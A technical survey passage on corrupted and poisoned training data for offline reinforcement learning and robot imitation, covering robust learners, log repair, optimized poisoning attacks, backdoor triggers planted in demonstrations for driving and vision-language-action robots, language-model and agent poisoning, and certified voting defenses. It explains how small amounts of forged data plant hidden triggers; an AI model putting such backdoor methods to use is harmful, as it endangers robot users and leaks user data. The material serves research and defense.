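In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted a randomly chosen 30% of the records in D4RL's medium-replay logs for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. In the random tests, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to each dimension of a state, action or next state, or replaced the reward with a random number between −30 and 30. In the adversarial tests, they used trained value networks to find harmful changes within the same one-standard-deviation limit, and they reversed the sign of the rewards.

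The table gives scores averaged over the three robots, with random corruption first and adversarial corruption second. EDAC and MSG are pessimistic learners that train several value networks and lower the value of actions on which the networks disagree. "Weighted MSG" is MSG with the uncertainty weights of Ye and colleagues.

| Learner | False states | False actions | False rewards | False next states | Average |
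|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.7 / 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 23.5 / 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 / 6.7 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 7.2 / −0.3 | 17.0 / 13.7 |
| Weighted MSG | 5.0 / 8.3 | 65.7 / 26.9 | 55.6 / 40.1 | 9.6 / 4.6 | 34.0 / 20.0 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 35.5 / 26.6 |
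| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 43.6 / 33.1 |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 / 52.2 | 72.7 / 53.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 | 57.6 / 54.0 | 60.0 / 56.2 |

The clone also scored 23.8 on clean data. Random errors in the actions did not lower its score, because they cancel out in an average, but adversarial errors of the same maximum size halved it.

No learner scored highest under every type of corruption. EDAC had the highest score with random false actions and nearly the lowest with false next states. The uncertainty weights doubled MSG's average score under random corruption, mainly by helping with false rewards and actions. They helped little with false next states, although the theory behind the weights also covers that case.

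Adversarial corruption sometimes does less harm than random corruption. EDAC did better with reversed rewards than with random ones, probably because the random rewards could be much larger.

### Why implicit Q-learning held up

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates each state's value by giving underestimates a weight of 0.7 and overestimates a weight of 0.3, which pulls the estimate toward the value of the better logged actions. It then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those with a higher estimated advantage. At the settings in these experiments, a false reward that raises an action's advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 4.5, but it can't add weight to an action that isn't in the logs.

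To find out which part of IQL protects it from corrupted data, Yang and colleagues corrupted 10% of every element and removed one part at a time. Scores fell somewhat when the cloning no longer favored better actions. When they kept the value estimates but trained the policy to maximize them directly, without cloning, the score dropped to nearly zero, below that of plain cloning. The weighted cloning therefore provides most of the protection.

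The observation that IQL withstands three of the four kinds of corruption comes from Hopper, where it scored 52.0 with random false states, 76.3 with false actions, 69.7 with false rewards and only 1.3 with false next states. IQL looks less robust when averaged over the three robots, because false states also lowered its scores considerably on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

They also prove that corruption costs IQL at most

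(2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest reward per step, M measures coverage, and ζ is the total corruption of the N records. False states and actions enter ζ only through a logarithm. The largest possible loss is 2R/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if √(Mζ/N) is below 1 − γ. With the γ of 0.99 from their experiments, the average corruption per record would have to be below 0.0001, even with perfect coverage. The proof also assumes that the learner already has the correct optimal value function, so it doesn't cover the stage at which false next states do their damage.

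### Three additions for robustness

A false next state can be one that no robot would ever reach, and the network may assign it an absurdly high or low value. Yang and colleagues found that these values gave the training targets a heavy-tailed distribution, while false rewards had no comparable effect. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution.

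IQL trains two networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lower estimate. This safeguard helped with three kinds of corruption but made the fourth, false next states, more damaging. The lower estimate kept feeding into new targets until the values diverged toward minus infinity. A version with a single network handled false next states better.

The simplest of Robust IQL's three changes to IQL is normalization, which rescales each dimension of the states and next states to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Earlier work had found that this helped little on clean data, but it helped IQL in most of the tests with corrupted data.

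The second change replaces squared loss with Huber loss, which for an error x is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, an error of 100 influences the estimate no more than an error of 1, whereas under squared loss it would have 100 times the influence.

The third change trains three or five value networks and takes a low quantile of their estimates instead of the minimum of two. Suppose five networks estimate an action's value as −50, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The minimum is −50, but the 0.25 quantile is 8. The networks tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so a low quantile gives those records less weight when the policy clones them. This penalizes suspicious actions in the log, unlike ordinary pessimism, which penalizes actions outside it.

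In ablations on Walker2d and Hopper, Yang and colleagues independently corrupted 20% of the states, actions, rewards and next states, so about 59% of the records contained at least one false element. Removing any of the three additions (normalization, the quantile and the Huber loss) lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. When they corrupted one element at a time, normalization helped with all four. The quantile helped more with false states and actions, and the Huber loss more with false rewards and next states. Together the additions raised the average score with randomly corrupted next states from 18.6 to 57.6 and made each round of training about 6% longer.

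### Sequence models and small logs

Decision Transformer does not estimate values. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from a recent stretch of the run and the total reward still to come. The user then specifies a high total. A false next state can give the network wrong information about one moment of a run, but the error does not spread to earlier steps through value estimates, and the surrounding states help to correct it.

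Yang and colleagues found that Decision Transformer scored 51.1 when trained on data with random false states, while robust IQL scored 39.4. With random false actions, Decision Transformer scored 20.7 and robust IQL scored 72.7. Decision Transformer learns by predicting the logged actions, so false actions corrupt its training directly.

In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated such tests on logs with a tenth of the trajectories. The full logs for the three robots contain 202,000 to 402,000 records. The table compares average scores at 30% random corruption. The full-log results come from Yang and colleagues, and the reduced-log results come from Xu, Yang and colleagues.

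| Learner | False actions, full log | False actions, a tenth | False rewards, full log | False rewards, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 25.7 | 8.1 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| Robust IQL | 72.7 | 12.8 | 70.5 | 18.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 20.7 | 19.3 | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | – | 29.5 | – | 31.5 |

Some of the drop comes from having less data rather than from corruption. False rewards don't affect a behavior clone, yet its score still fell from 23.8 to 10.6 on the reduced logs. Robust IQL lost much more and fell behind Decision Transformer in both tests on those logs. Each paper used its own implementations of the learners, so small differences between their results mean little, but the change in robust IQL is far too large to dismiss.

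Robust Decision Transformer adds three techniques, one of which is embedding dropout. This randomly blanks out parts of the network's internal description of each input during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one feature. It worked better than blanking out whole states or raw measurements, which lost too much information.

Gaussian weighting multiplies the loss on each record by exp(−βδ²), where δ is the error of the network's current prediction. With β = 1, a record with an error of 0.5 keeps 78% of its weight, while one with an error of 2 keeps less than 2%. The third technique, iterative correction, starts halfway through training. If the error on an action or reward is far above average, the algorithm permanently replaces the logged value with its own prediction.

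On nine small logs, including some from a simulated kitchen and a robot hand, the robust version of Decision Transformer averaged 57.8 under random corruption. The original Decision Transformer averaged 45.1, plain behavior cloning 31.1, robust IQL 29.3 and weighted MSG 3.5. When an adversary falsified the actions, the robust version scored 45.3 and the original 22.1. Gaussian weighting seemed to contribute most to the improvement. Using a transformer for robust IQL's policy raised its score, but it still scored below the robust Decision Transformer.

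Both the weighting and the correction treat surprising records as false. Like the reweighting scheme of Sasaki and Yamashina, they could therefore discard a rare but correct action, or accept a false one that appears often enough to become predictable. Xu, Yang and colleagues also helped the algorithm in their experiments by turning on action correction only when the actions were false, and reward correction only when the rewards were false.

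### Repairing the records

Even a filter that deletes every corrupted record leaves the learner with less data and with gaps in its runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter in *ADG* and found that it didn't fully restore performance, particularly on small logs. Sequence models did especially badly because they need unbroken stretches of a run.

ADG tries to repair the false records instead. It relies on diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from data. An ordinary diffusion model trained on a corrupted log soon learns to reproduce the errors as if they were genuine, so ADG works in three stages:

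1. Train a detector on short stretches of the log after adding a lot of extra noise. The extra noise drowns out the difference between clean and corrupted records, so the detector learns what runs generally look like without memorizing the errors.
2. Use the detector to estimate how much noise each original record contains. Set aside the noisiest records and train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, on the rest.
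3. Run the denoiser on the records set aside, and put the repaired versions back into the log.

Any learner can then use the repaired log. The table shows average scores over 12 logs, some cut to 10% or 1% of their original size, with random corruption at a 30% rate.

| Learner | False states | Same log, repaired | False states, actions and rewards | Same log, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
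| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

Repairing the log helped every learner and also raised all the averages under adversarial corruption. In most cases, an ordinary learner trained on the repaired log beat its robust version trained on the corrupted log. The exception was Decision Transformer with random errors in all three elements, where the ordinary version scored 41.0 after repair and the robust version scored 51.8 without it.

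Robust IQL did no better than plain IQL on the unrepaired logs with false states. One reason may be the way the researchers stored the data. Yang and colleagues corrupted separate records, so a false state left the previous record's next state intact. Liu, Yang and colleagues corrupted whole trajectories, where each state is also the next state of the record before it. Corrupting 30% of the states then gives about half of the records a false state, a false next state or both. On the full logs for the same three robots, robust IQL averaged 22.7 in the trajectory tests, compared with 39.4 in the original tests.

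The theory behind ADG assumes that corruption is added noise. A forged record of a plausible run along a bad route would contain no such noise, so the detector would probably miss it.

### Random actions during data collection

Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, tested a learner that generates each action in a single pass from the state and random noise. During training it generates 32 actions for each state. The logged action attracts all of them, and they repel one another so that they don't collapse into a single choice. A value estimate also pulls them toward better actions. If a random action in the log doesn't lead to reward, the value estimate can counteract the pull toward that action.

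Drift Q-Learning was tested on two tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots, after 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions in the data were replaced with random ones. In a task where an arm moves a cube, it had the highest success rate at every level. In a maze with a four-legged robot, ReBRAC, a simpler learner that also combines value estimates with cloning, did better at the lower levels, but Drift Q-Learning's success rate fell less as the level rose and was higher at 40%. Without the added random actions, the two learners had similar success rates, at 95% and 91% in the maze and 93% and 92% with the cube.

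These percentages are not comparable with the 30% in the other tests. Houssaini and colleagues changed how the robot behaves while collecting data, so the records appear to describe random actions accurately. Unlike false labels on a finished log, these records remain useful to a value learner and may even improve coverage. The 40% is a noise rate in the terms of Sriraman and colleagues.

### Optimized attacks

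An attacker can do far more damage by choosing which records to change. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li give more of the attack budget to the records that influence the learner most. The table shows their results on Walker2d, in raw reward, for a budget that appears to correspond to 1% of the records and a change of size 0.5. BCQ and BEAR are older learners that also stay close to the log.

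| Learner | Clean log | Random noise | Optimized attack | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 681 | 82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 522 | 83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 411 | 85% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,197 | 33% |

Random noise with the same budget lowered these learners' scores by 2% to 15%. IQL was again the most robust. It had by far the lowest clean score but still scored higher than the others after the attack.

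Concentrating the changes in fewer records did much more damage. CQL lost only 28% when 10% of the records were changed by 0.05, although the product of the two numbers was the same. Most of the new attack's advantage over random noise came from choosing the right records and direction, since an older attack with a fixed limit per record already brought CQL down to 929. In one of the seven CQL settings, the older attack did slightly more damage than the new one.

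Qiu, Zhao and Li report results for only one robot. They also say that the changes evade detection but give no results from a detector, so this claim is much less well supported than their claim about the damage.

### Why one corruption rate is not a breakdown point

A successful attack can set an upper limit on a learner's breakdown point. If we define breakdown as an 80% loss, the attack on CQL puts that learner's breakdown point on Walker2d at roughly 1% or less. A good score at 30% random corruption doesn't set a lower limit, because another kind of corruption might cause a breakdown with far fewer records. Nor does a bad score at 30% show the corruption rate at which failure began. Yang and colleagues varied the rate from 0 to 50% on Walker2d and found that EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive at 10%, except to false actions.

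The size of each change matters as much as the number of records changed. Yang and colleagues doubled the limit on adversarial changes to two standard deviations while still corrupting 30% of the records. Robust IQL's score on Walker2d with corrupted actions fell from 66.1 to 7.9. When the changes were random noise, the same doubling lowered the score only from 84.6 to 82.9. A true breakdown point is defined with no limit on the size of the changes.

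The size of the log matters partly because errors at a rate of 30% can form a local majority by chance. This happens about once in 100,000 logs in a place with 100 records, but 16% of the time in a place with five. Networks share information between places, so these figures don't translate directly into scores, but they help to explain why the same rate does more harm in a small log. An adversary who can choose which records to corrupt can create a local majority deliberately.

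Tolerance also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the records in four mazes where the robot earns a reward only at the goal, and limited the noise in states to 0.3 standard deviations. IQL averaged 49 with false actions but only 5 with false states. Its average on clean logs from the same mazes is 53, according to the published scores that Houssaini and colleagues collected. The plain clone scored 0 in these tests, but it scores almost 0 on the clean logs too, so its score does not measure the effect of corruption.

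Benchmark scores depend partly on well-chosen settings. Yang and colleagues used different settings for robust IQL depending on the robot and which element of the data was false, and found that false next states call for a less severe quantile than other kinds of corruption. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared detection thresholds for ADG by measuring how closely the repaired log matched the original. Houssaini and colleagues recommend tuning the balance between cloning and value for each environment. In the maze, too little weight on cloning made the policy collapse late in training.

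A user who has only a corrupted log doesn't know which element is false and has no original to compare it with. Choosing settings by reward on the corrupted log could favor a policy that exploits the false rewards. A fairer test would fix the settings before corrupting the data, or choose them using only the corrupted log, and then vary the rate, size and location of the errors.

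## Hidden triggers planted in demonstrations

A backdoor changes a policy's behavior only when a trigger appears, and planting one can take very little data. Published attacks use anywhere from about one poisoned demonstration to 200,000 poisoned records, but few studies search for the smallest amount that works.

### Why a trigger needs so little data

In the earlier example, forged records teach the delivery robot to turn into the road when it sees a yellow sticker on a gate. If 50 of the log's 10,000 records are forged, they make up 0.5% of the log but 100% of the records that show a sticker. To make the robot turn into the road at every gate, with or without a sticker, the forged records would have to outnumber the genuine ones at the gates.

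A neural network doesn't treat each image separately, though. A gate with a sticker looks much like a gate without one, and the genuine records all show the robot going straight. Whether the network learns to make an exception for the sticker depends on its training loss. If it ignores the sticker and gives the turn a probability of 1%, each false record adds a log loss of 4.6, and all 50 add 230. Learning the exception removes nearly all of this loss and need not increase the loss on the genuine records, since none of them shows a sticker. If the false records had no sticker either, making the turn more likely on them would increase the loss on the genuine records.

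Open sabotage can take as little corrupted data as a backdoor. The attack in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* crippled CQL without a trigger by changing only about 1% of the records, a smaller share than in many backdoor studies. But anyone who tests the resulting policy will see that it is broken.

### Correct actions with altered images

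Many backdoor attacks put wrong actions in the log, which a careful reviewer might notice. Kalra and colleagues changed only the images and left every action as it was, a method called clean-label poisoning. They added a small colored patch to some images in which the driver was correctly accelerating. The clone could then learn to associate the patch with accelerating.

The task was a simulated car race with five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The researchers altered 5% of the acceleration records, or 2.31% of the dataset. A clone trained on clean data accelerated in 30.8% of images with a red patch, and a clone trained on the poisoned data did so in 96.5%. Without the patch, the poisoned clone earned an average reward of 839, compared with 841 for the clean one.

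The ordinary reward stayed roughly level until 70–80% of the acceleration records, or about a third of the dataset, carried the patch. Visibly damaging the policy therefore took roughly 15 times as much poison as controlling it. The reward collapsed at 100%, which Kalra and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the log then contained no examples of accelerating without the patch, so the clone did not learn to accelerate on a normal road.

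Correct labels make a trigger harder to learn. If the clone already gives acceleration a probability of 90% based on the road alone, learning the patch reduces the loss by only 0.1 per record, compared with 4.6 in the sticker example. This may be why a less conspicuous patch of random noise gave only 80% control with the same amount of poison. Near-total control required poisoning 20–25% of the acceleration records, or about 10% of the dataset.

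Controlling single actions did not always ruin the run. Activating the red patch up to 100 times at random moments lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited until the policy was confident of a different action, such as a turn in a sharp bend, the average fell to −4,732. The damage varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 1,179 on that average. Activating the noise patch at moments timed this way lowered the reward from 858 to 577.

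This timing requires the attacker to alter the camera image during the run and see the probabilities that the policy gives to each action, so a sticker by the road isn't enough. The evidence comes from one simulated task, and the expert was a trained program, so its driving was probably more consistent than a person's. The paper doesn't state the size of the dataset, so the 2.31% can't be converted into a number of records.

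### Forged records with rewards

Rewards don't protect a learner from backdoors if the attacker can forge the rewards too. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who can edit and republish a dataset but cannot access the simulator or the training process. They replaced 10% of the records in four logs with records that show a trigger, a poor action and a high reward. This came to 10,000 records for a driving task, 100,000 each for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 200,000 for Hopper.

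They trained nine learners on each log. Without the trigger, the average reward was 3.4% lower than after training on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, the reward fell by 47% in the driving task and by 54–65% in the robot tasks, where a full run has 1,000 steps. Spreading the same 20 steps evenly over a robot's run lowered the reward by only 13–28%, presumably because a robot can often recover from one bad step but not from 20 in a row.

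Gong and colleagues also tested the trigger on policies trained on clean data, to check whether it disrupted the robots even without poisoning. In a setting where the trigger reduced the poisoned policies' reward by 27.4%, it reduced the clean policies' reward by 3.3%.

Pessimism helped little. As with the forged runs through the alley, the false records make the bad action look familiar. With 20 consecutive triggered steps, the pessimistic learner CQL lost 49.5% of its reward on average, IQL lost 53.0% and a plain clone lost 59.9%. One learner without pessimism lost slightly less than CQL, but it performed so poorly on most tasks that it had little reward to lose.

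Gong and colleagues tested no rate below 10%, so their results don't establish the minimum needed for the attack to work. They chose 10% because higher rates reduced ordinary performance, which would make the attack easier to notice.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Engineers usually fine-tune a large pretrained model on their own task demonstrations, often a few hundred. A small percentage of a dataset this size can be a handful of demonstrations.

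In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that makes a robot arm open its gripper and drop what it is carrying. The attacker can alter some demonstrations but has no access to the model. The clean data consisted of 432 demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.31%, or about one demonstration. With a visual trigger, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second in 98.7% of trials, and the model kept 99.2% of its ordinary success rate.

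A trigger phrase in the instruction was much less reliable. It worked every time with 5% of the demonstrations poisoned, but in only 67% of trials on average at 1.25% and 31% at 0.31%. At the two lower rates, the standard deviation over three training runs was more than 50 percentage points, so the phrase must have worked almost always after some runs and almost never after others. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the attack as requiring both a visual and a verbal trigger. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, removing the phrase made no difference as long as the visual trigger was there.

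Making a robot carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice is harder. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, added demonstrations in which a person steers the arm to pick up a particular box instead of the object named in the instruction. At a poisoning rate of 10%, or five to six demonstrations alongside 50 clean ones for each task, the model π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials when the box was present, and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. Without the box, neither model performed notably worse. The records accurately describe what the arm did, so a check for faulty sensors or inconsistent movements would not flag them.

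*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of attack with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. Averaged over four models and four sets of tasks, the box method of Zhou and colleagues made the original task fail in 80% of triggered trials but achieved the attacker's goal in only 13%. The paper's new attack achieved the goal in 78.2%, and success without the trigger was 3.8 percentage points below published results for clean models. But the paper's attacker also controls the training, so the 78.2% doesn't show what poisoned data alone can do.

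An attacker who controls training may not need to rely mainly on poisoned records. *BadVLA* (2025) used such control to make models fail almost every time a trigger appeared. Its comparison method, which only poisoned the data, produced models that failed every task with or without the trigger. Later attacks by Xu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues also poisoned only the data, but their models still worked when the trigger was absent.

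The table compares the studies that report both the amount of poison and its effect. "Data" means the attacker can change or add training data but doesn't control the training.

| Study | Attacker controls | Poisoned amount | Effect of the trigger | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Data | 2.31% of records | Chosen action in 96.5% of images | Reward of 839, against 841 |
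| Gong and colleagues | Data | 10% of records (10,000–200,000) | Reward 47–65% lower | Reward 3.4% lower |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation | Data | 0.31% of demonstrations (about 1 of 432) | Gripper opens in 98.7% of trials | 99.2% of clean success rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Data | 10% of demonstrations (5–6 per task) | Attacker's task completed in 58.4% or 97.0% of trials | Almost unchanged |
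| Huang and colleagues, simulation | Data and training | 1% of demonstrations | Attacker's task completed in 78.2% of trials | 3.8 points lower |
| Huang and colleagues, real robot | Data and training | 1% of demonstrations (2 per task) | Attacker's task completed in 57.5% of trials | 60.0% success, against 62.5% |

Backdoors work less well on real robots than in simulation. Xu and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations for a real arm, more than ten times their lowest rate in simulation, but the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials. One reason is that the trigger shifts in the camera image as the arm moves. In simulation, moving the visual trigger from the corner of the image to the center reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. *BEAT*, a study of visual backdoors in robot agents, notes that objects also look different as viewpoint and lighting change, which makes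 them harder to use as triggers.

*AttackVLA* (2025) reports another attack on a real arm, which completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials. Huang and colleagues reached 57.5% with two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The original task failed in 90% of their trials with the trigger and 40% without it, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 90%.

Language-model agents that learn from logs of tool use face a similar risk. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that poisoning 2% of the logged runs was enough to make an agent leak confidential user data more than 80% of the time when a trigger was present.

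### Whether the number or the share matters

Collecting more clean data can help against a backdoor that requires a certain share of the log to be poisoned, but not against one that requires a certain number of poisoned records.

The sticker example partly supports both views. Fifty false records add 230 to the total loss whether the log has 10,000 records or a million, and extra clean records without stickers don't increase the penalty for learning the exception. However, a network learns from small random batches. In the larger log, false records would appear in those batches a hundredth as often, so the network might finish training before it had learned the exception.

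The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from language models. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

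A clone with discrete actions learns by the same log loss as a language model, so a similar rule could apply to it. The experiments on action policies don't settle this, because none of those in the table adds clean records while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. Raising the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size increases both the number of poisoned records and their share. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about images, has the same limitation. Triggers that worked poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% became reliable at about 5%, but the improvement could come from the larger number of poisoned records, their larger share, or both.

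Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that the share of poisoned demonstrations matters. They found that in ordinary training with 1% poison, clean and poisoned demonstrations pulled the network's parameters in conflicting directions 68% of the time. Clean demonstrations can therefore hinder a backdoor even without containing the trigger. But they measured this at only one poisoning rate, so the result doesn't show how much more clean data would stop the attack.

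The required number also depends on the behavior. One poisoned demonstration was enough to make a gripper open, a simple action the model already knew. With 1% poison, the arms in the tests of Huang and colleagues nearly always approached the trigger object, even under the weaker attacks. Those attacks mostly failed later, so the models had learned to respond to the trigger but not to complete the new task. In one test of the box method, the share of trials still on course fell by 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it.

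Producing gibberish is more like opening a gripper than carrying an object to a new place. A near-constant number is therefore plausible for backdoors that trigger one familiar action, but much less certain for those that require a long sequence of actions. The figure of 250 doesn't apply to either kind. It would be more than half of the 432 demonstrations that Xu and colleagues used, and a single demonstration can contain dozens of poisoned steps, which the model may see several times during fine-tuning.

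The question is even more open for a policy that learns from rewards. The false reward must outweigh value estimates from the rest of the log, and Gong and colleagues varied only the share of poisoned data. Relying on dilution as a defense would be unwise until someone tests this.

### Searching for poisoned records

Several methods that help with ordinary bad data are poorly suited to stopping backdoors. Agia and colleagues score demonstrations by their influence on successful and failed test runs. If the trigger never appears in those runs, the scores provide no direct evidence against the poisoned demonstrations. A median-based learner like that of Liu, Tang and colleagues might ignore a few records with surprising actions, but it is less likely to ignore clean-label poison, where the actions are correct and easy to predict.

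Gong and colleagues tested three detectors developed for image classifiers. Two flag inputs as poisoned based on the network's internal response to each one. In the robot tasks, only 5–19% of the inputs they flagged were poisoned, on average. Picking inputs at random would give about 10% if a tenth of all inputs were poisoned. The third detector tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained policy, and it identified a trigger in only 2 of 36 policies.

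Detection succeeded in some cases, which the averages don't show. In the driving task, one detector found every poisoned input with no false alarms when the policy was trained with CQL, but found none when the policy was trained with any of three other algorithms. Gong and colleagues suggest that the white patch they used as a trigger in this task stood out from the surrounding pixels. A user who doesn't know whether a policy has a backdoor can't tell whether the detector works on it.

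The trigger may not be visible in a single image. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's starting position as the trigger and poisons 10 of the 100 demonstrations for each of five real tasks. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies backdoors that a second signal can suppress. A test could miss such a backdoor even if it includes the right trigger.

Gong and colleagues also recommend that publishers release a digital fingerprint of each dataset, so users can check whether anyone has altered their copy. The fingerprint protects against tampering after publication, but not against a contributor who supplied poisoned records before publication.

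### Retraining and monitoring

Fine-tuning on clean data is a common remedy, but the new data, like the original log, contain no examples of what to do when the trigger appears. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned policies on the clean records that the forged ones had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training. Performance with the trigger present changed by between −0.9% and +8.1% across the four tasks.

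Huang and colleagues had slightly more success defending against their own attack. On one set of tasks, the attack initially succeeded in 86.4% of trials. Its success rate fell to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and 73.4% after 5,000. But the longer fine-tuning also lowered the robot's ordinary success rate from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the attack's decline may only reflect a less capable robot. The attack still succeeded in 75.2% of trials when the camera images were compressed and 72.6% when they were blurred.

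Without a proved limit on what poisoned data can do, the remaining option is to monitor the robot while it works. Xu and colleagues suggest checking safety-critical actions before the robot carries them out, for instance by delaying the release of an object if the situation doesn't call for it. They didn't test this, but it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

Such a check has to cover very different failures. *TMT* (2026), which develops a detector that runs while the robot operates, illustrates three attacks on a task of putting groceries in a basket. In one, the arm moves away from the objects. In another, the gripper opens too early. In the third, the arm smoothly picks up and carries the wrong object. A rule about when the gripper may open would catch the second failure, but could easily miss the third if the robot released the wrong object in a safe place.

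## Certificates that bound the effect of poisoned records

A certificate proves that changing up to a given number of records or trajectories in a particular log cannot alter a stated property of the policy, such as its action in one state or its average reward. Such a proof is valuable because a backdoor can survive testing, filtering and retraining. A certificate is calculated from one log and the policies trained on it, whereas worst-case lower bounds describe the hardest tasks of a given kind. The certified numbers are mostly small so far, and obtaining them usually reduces the policy's ordinary performance.

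### Splitting the log and voting

COPA, the method of Wu and colleagues, adapts a defense for image classifiers:

1. Assign every trajectory to one of u groups, using a fixed formula that depends only on the trajectory itself.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes. A fixed order of the actions breaks ties.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, because the formula keeps every other trajectory in the same group as before. The policy for that group may change completely, but it has only one vote.

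Suppose the delivery robot has 50 such policies, and in some state 34 vote to brake, 12 to accelerate and 4 to turn. If an adversary switches 10 votes from braking to accelerating, braking still wins by 24 to 22. Switching 11 produces a tie at 23, which the fixed order breaks. The state therefore tolerates 11 changes if ties go to braking and 10 if they go to accelerating.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, and it can change two votes if the old and new versions belong to different groups. The guarantee in the example therefore covers only five replacements.

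Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the log doesn't have to be clean. If the log we have differs from the clean one by at most ten additions or removals, the policies trained on the clean log would also have voted to brake.

Even when all 50 policies agree, the vote can withstand only 24 or 25 changes, however large the log is. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves each policy with less data.

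### From single actions to total reward

To turn these guarantees into a floor on reward, Wu and colleagues work out which actions an adversary could force in each state. With the votes above, accelerating becomes possible after 11 or 12 changes and turning after 15 or 16, depending on the tie-break. They assume that the task always starts in the same state and that an action always has the same result. The search then goes as follows:

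1. Follow the run that the policy takes without poisoning, and record its reward.
2. Raise the permitted number of changes until another action becomes possible somewhere along the runs found so far.
3. Follow every new branch to its end. The lowest reward on any branch is the new floor.
4. Repeat up to the largest number of changes of interest.

This floor can be lower than necessary because the search lets the adversary corrupt different groups in each state, even though the poisoned groups would actually stay the same for the whole run.

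The number of branches can also grow exponentially with the length of the run. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only 400 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, and 75 steps of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball. In that time an unpoisoned policy earns 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout, so these floors cover only a small part of each game. In Highway, a driving simulation, they could search the full 30 steps.

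### Voting over time

A run can depend on a few states where the vote is close. To protect these states, Wu and colleagues also combine the policies' votes from several recent states.

In one example, six policies choose between two actions. The current vote is 3 to 3, so changing one vote can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, however, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6, a margin of 30. One poisoned policy can shift this margin by at most 14, by moving its seven votes from the first action to the second, so it takes three poisoned policies to reverse the decision.

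A third version uses whichever number of recent states gives the largest average margin. In the same example, it tolerates only one poisoned policy, because the adversary can also influence that choice.

The table gives results for 50 groups and DQN, a standard value learner. Tolerance is the average number of trajectories that can be added or removed without changing the action in a state.

| Environment | Reward, one policy | Reward, voting | Reward, voting over four steps | Tolerance, voting | Tolerance, voting over four steps |
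|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

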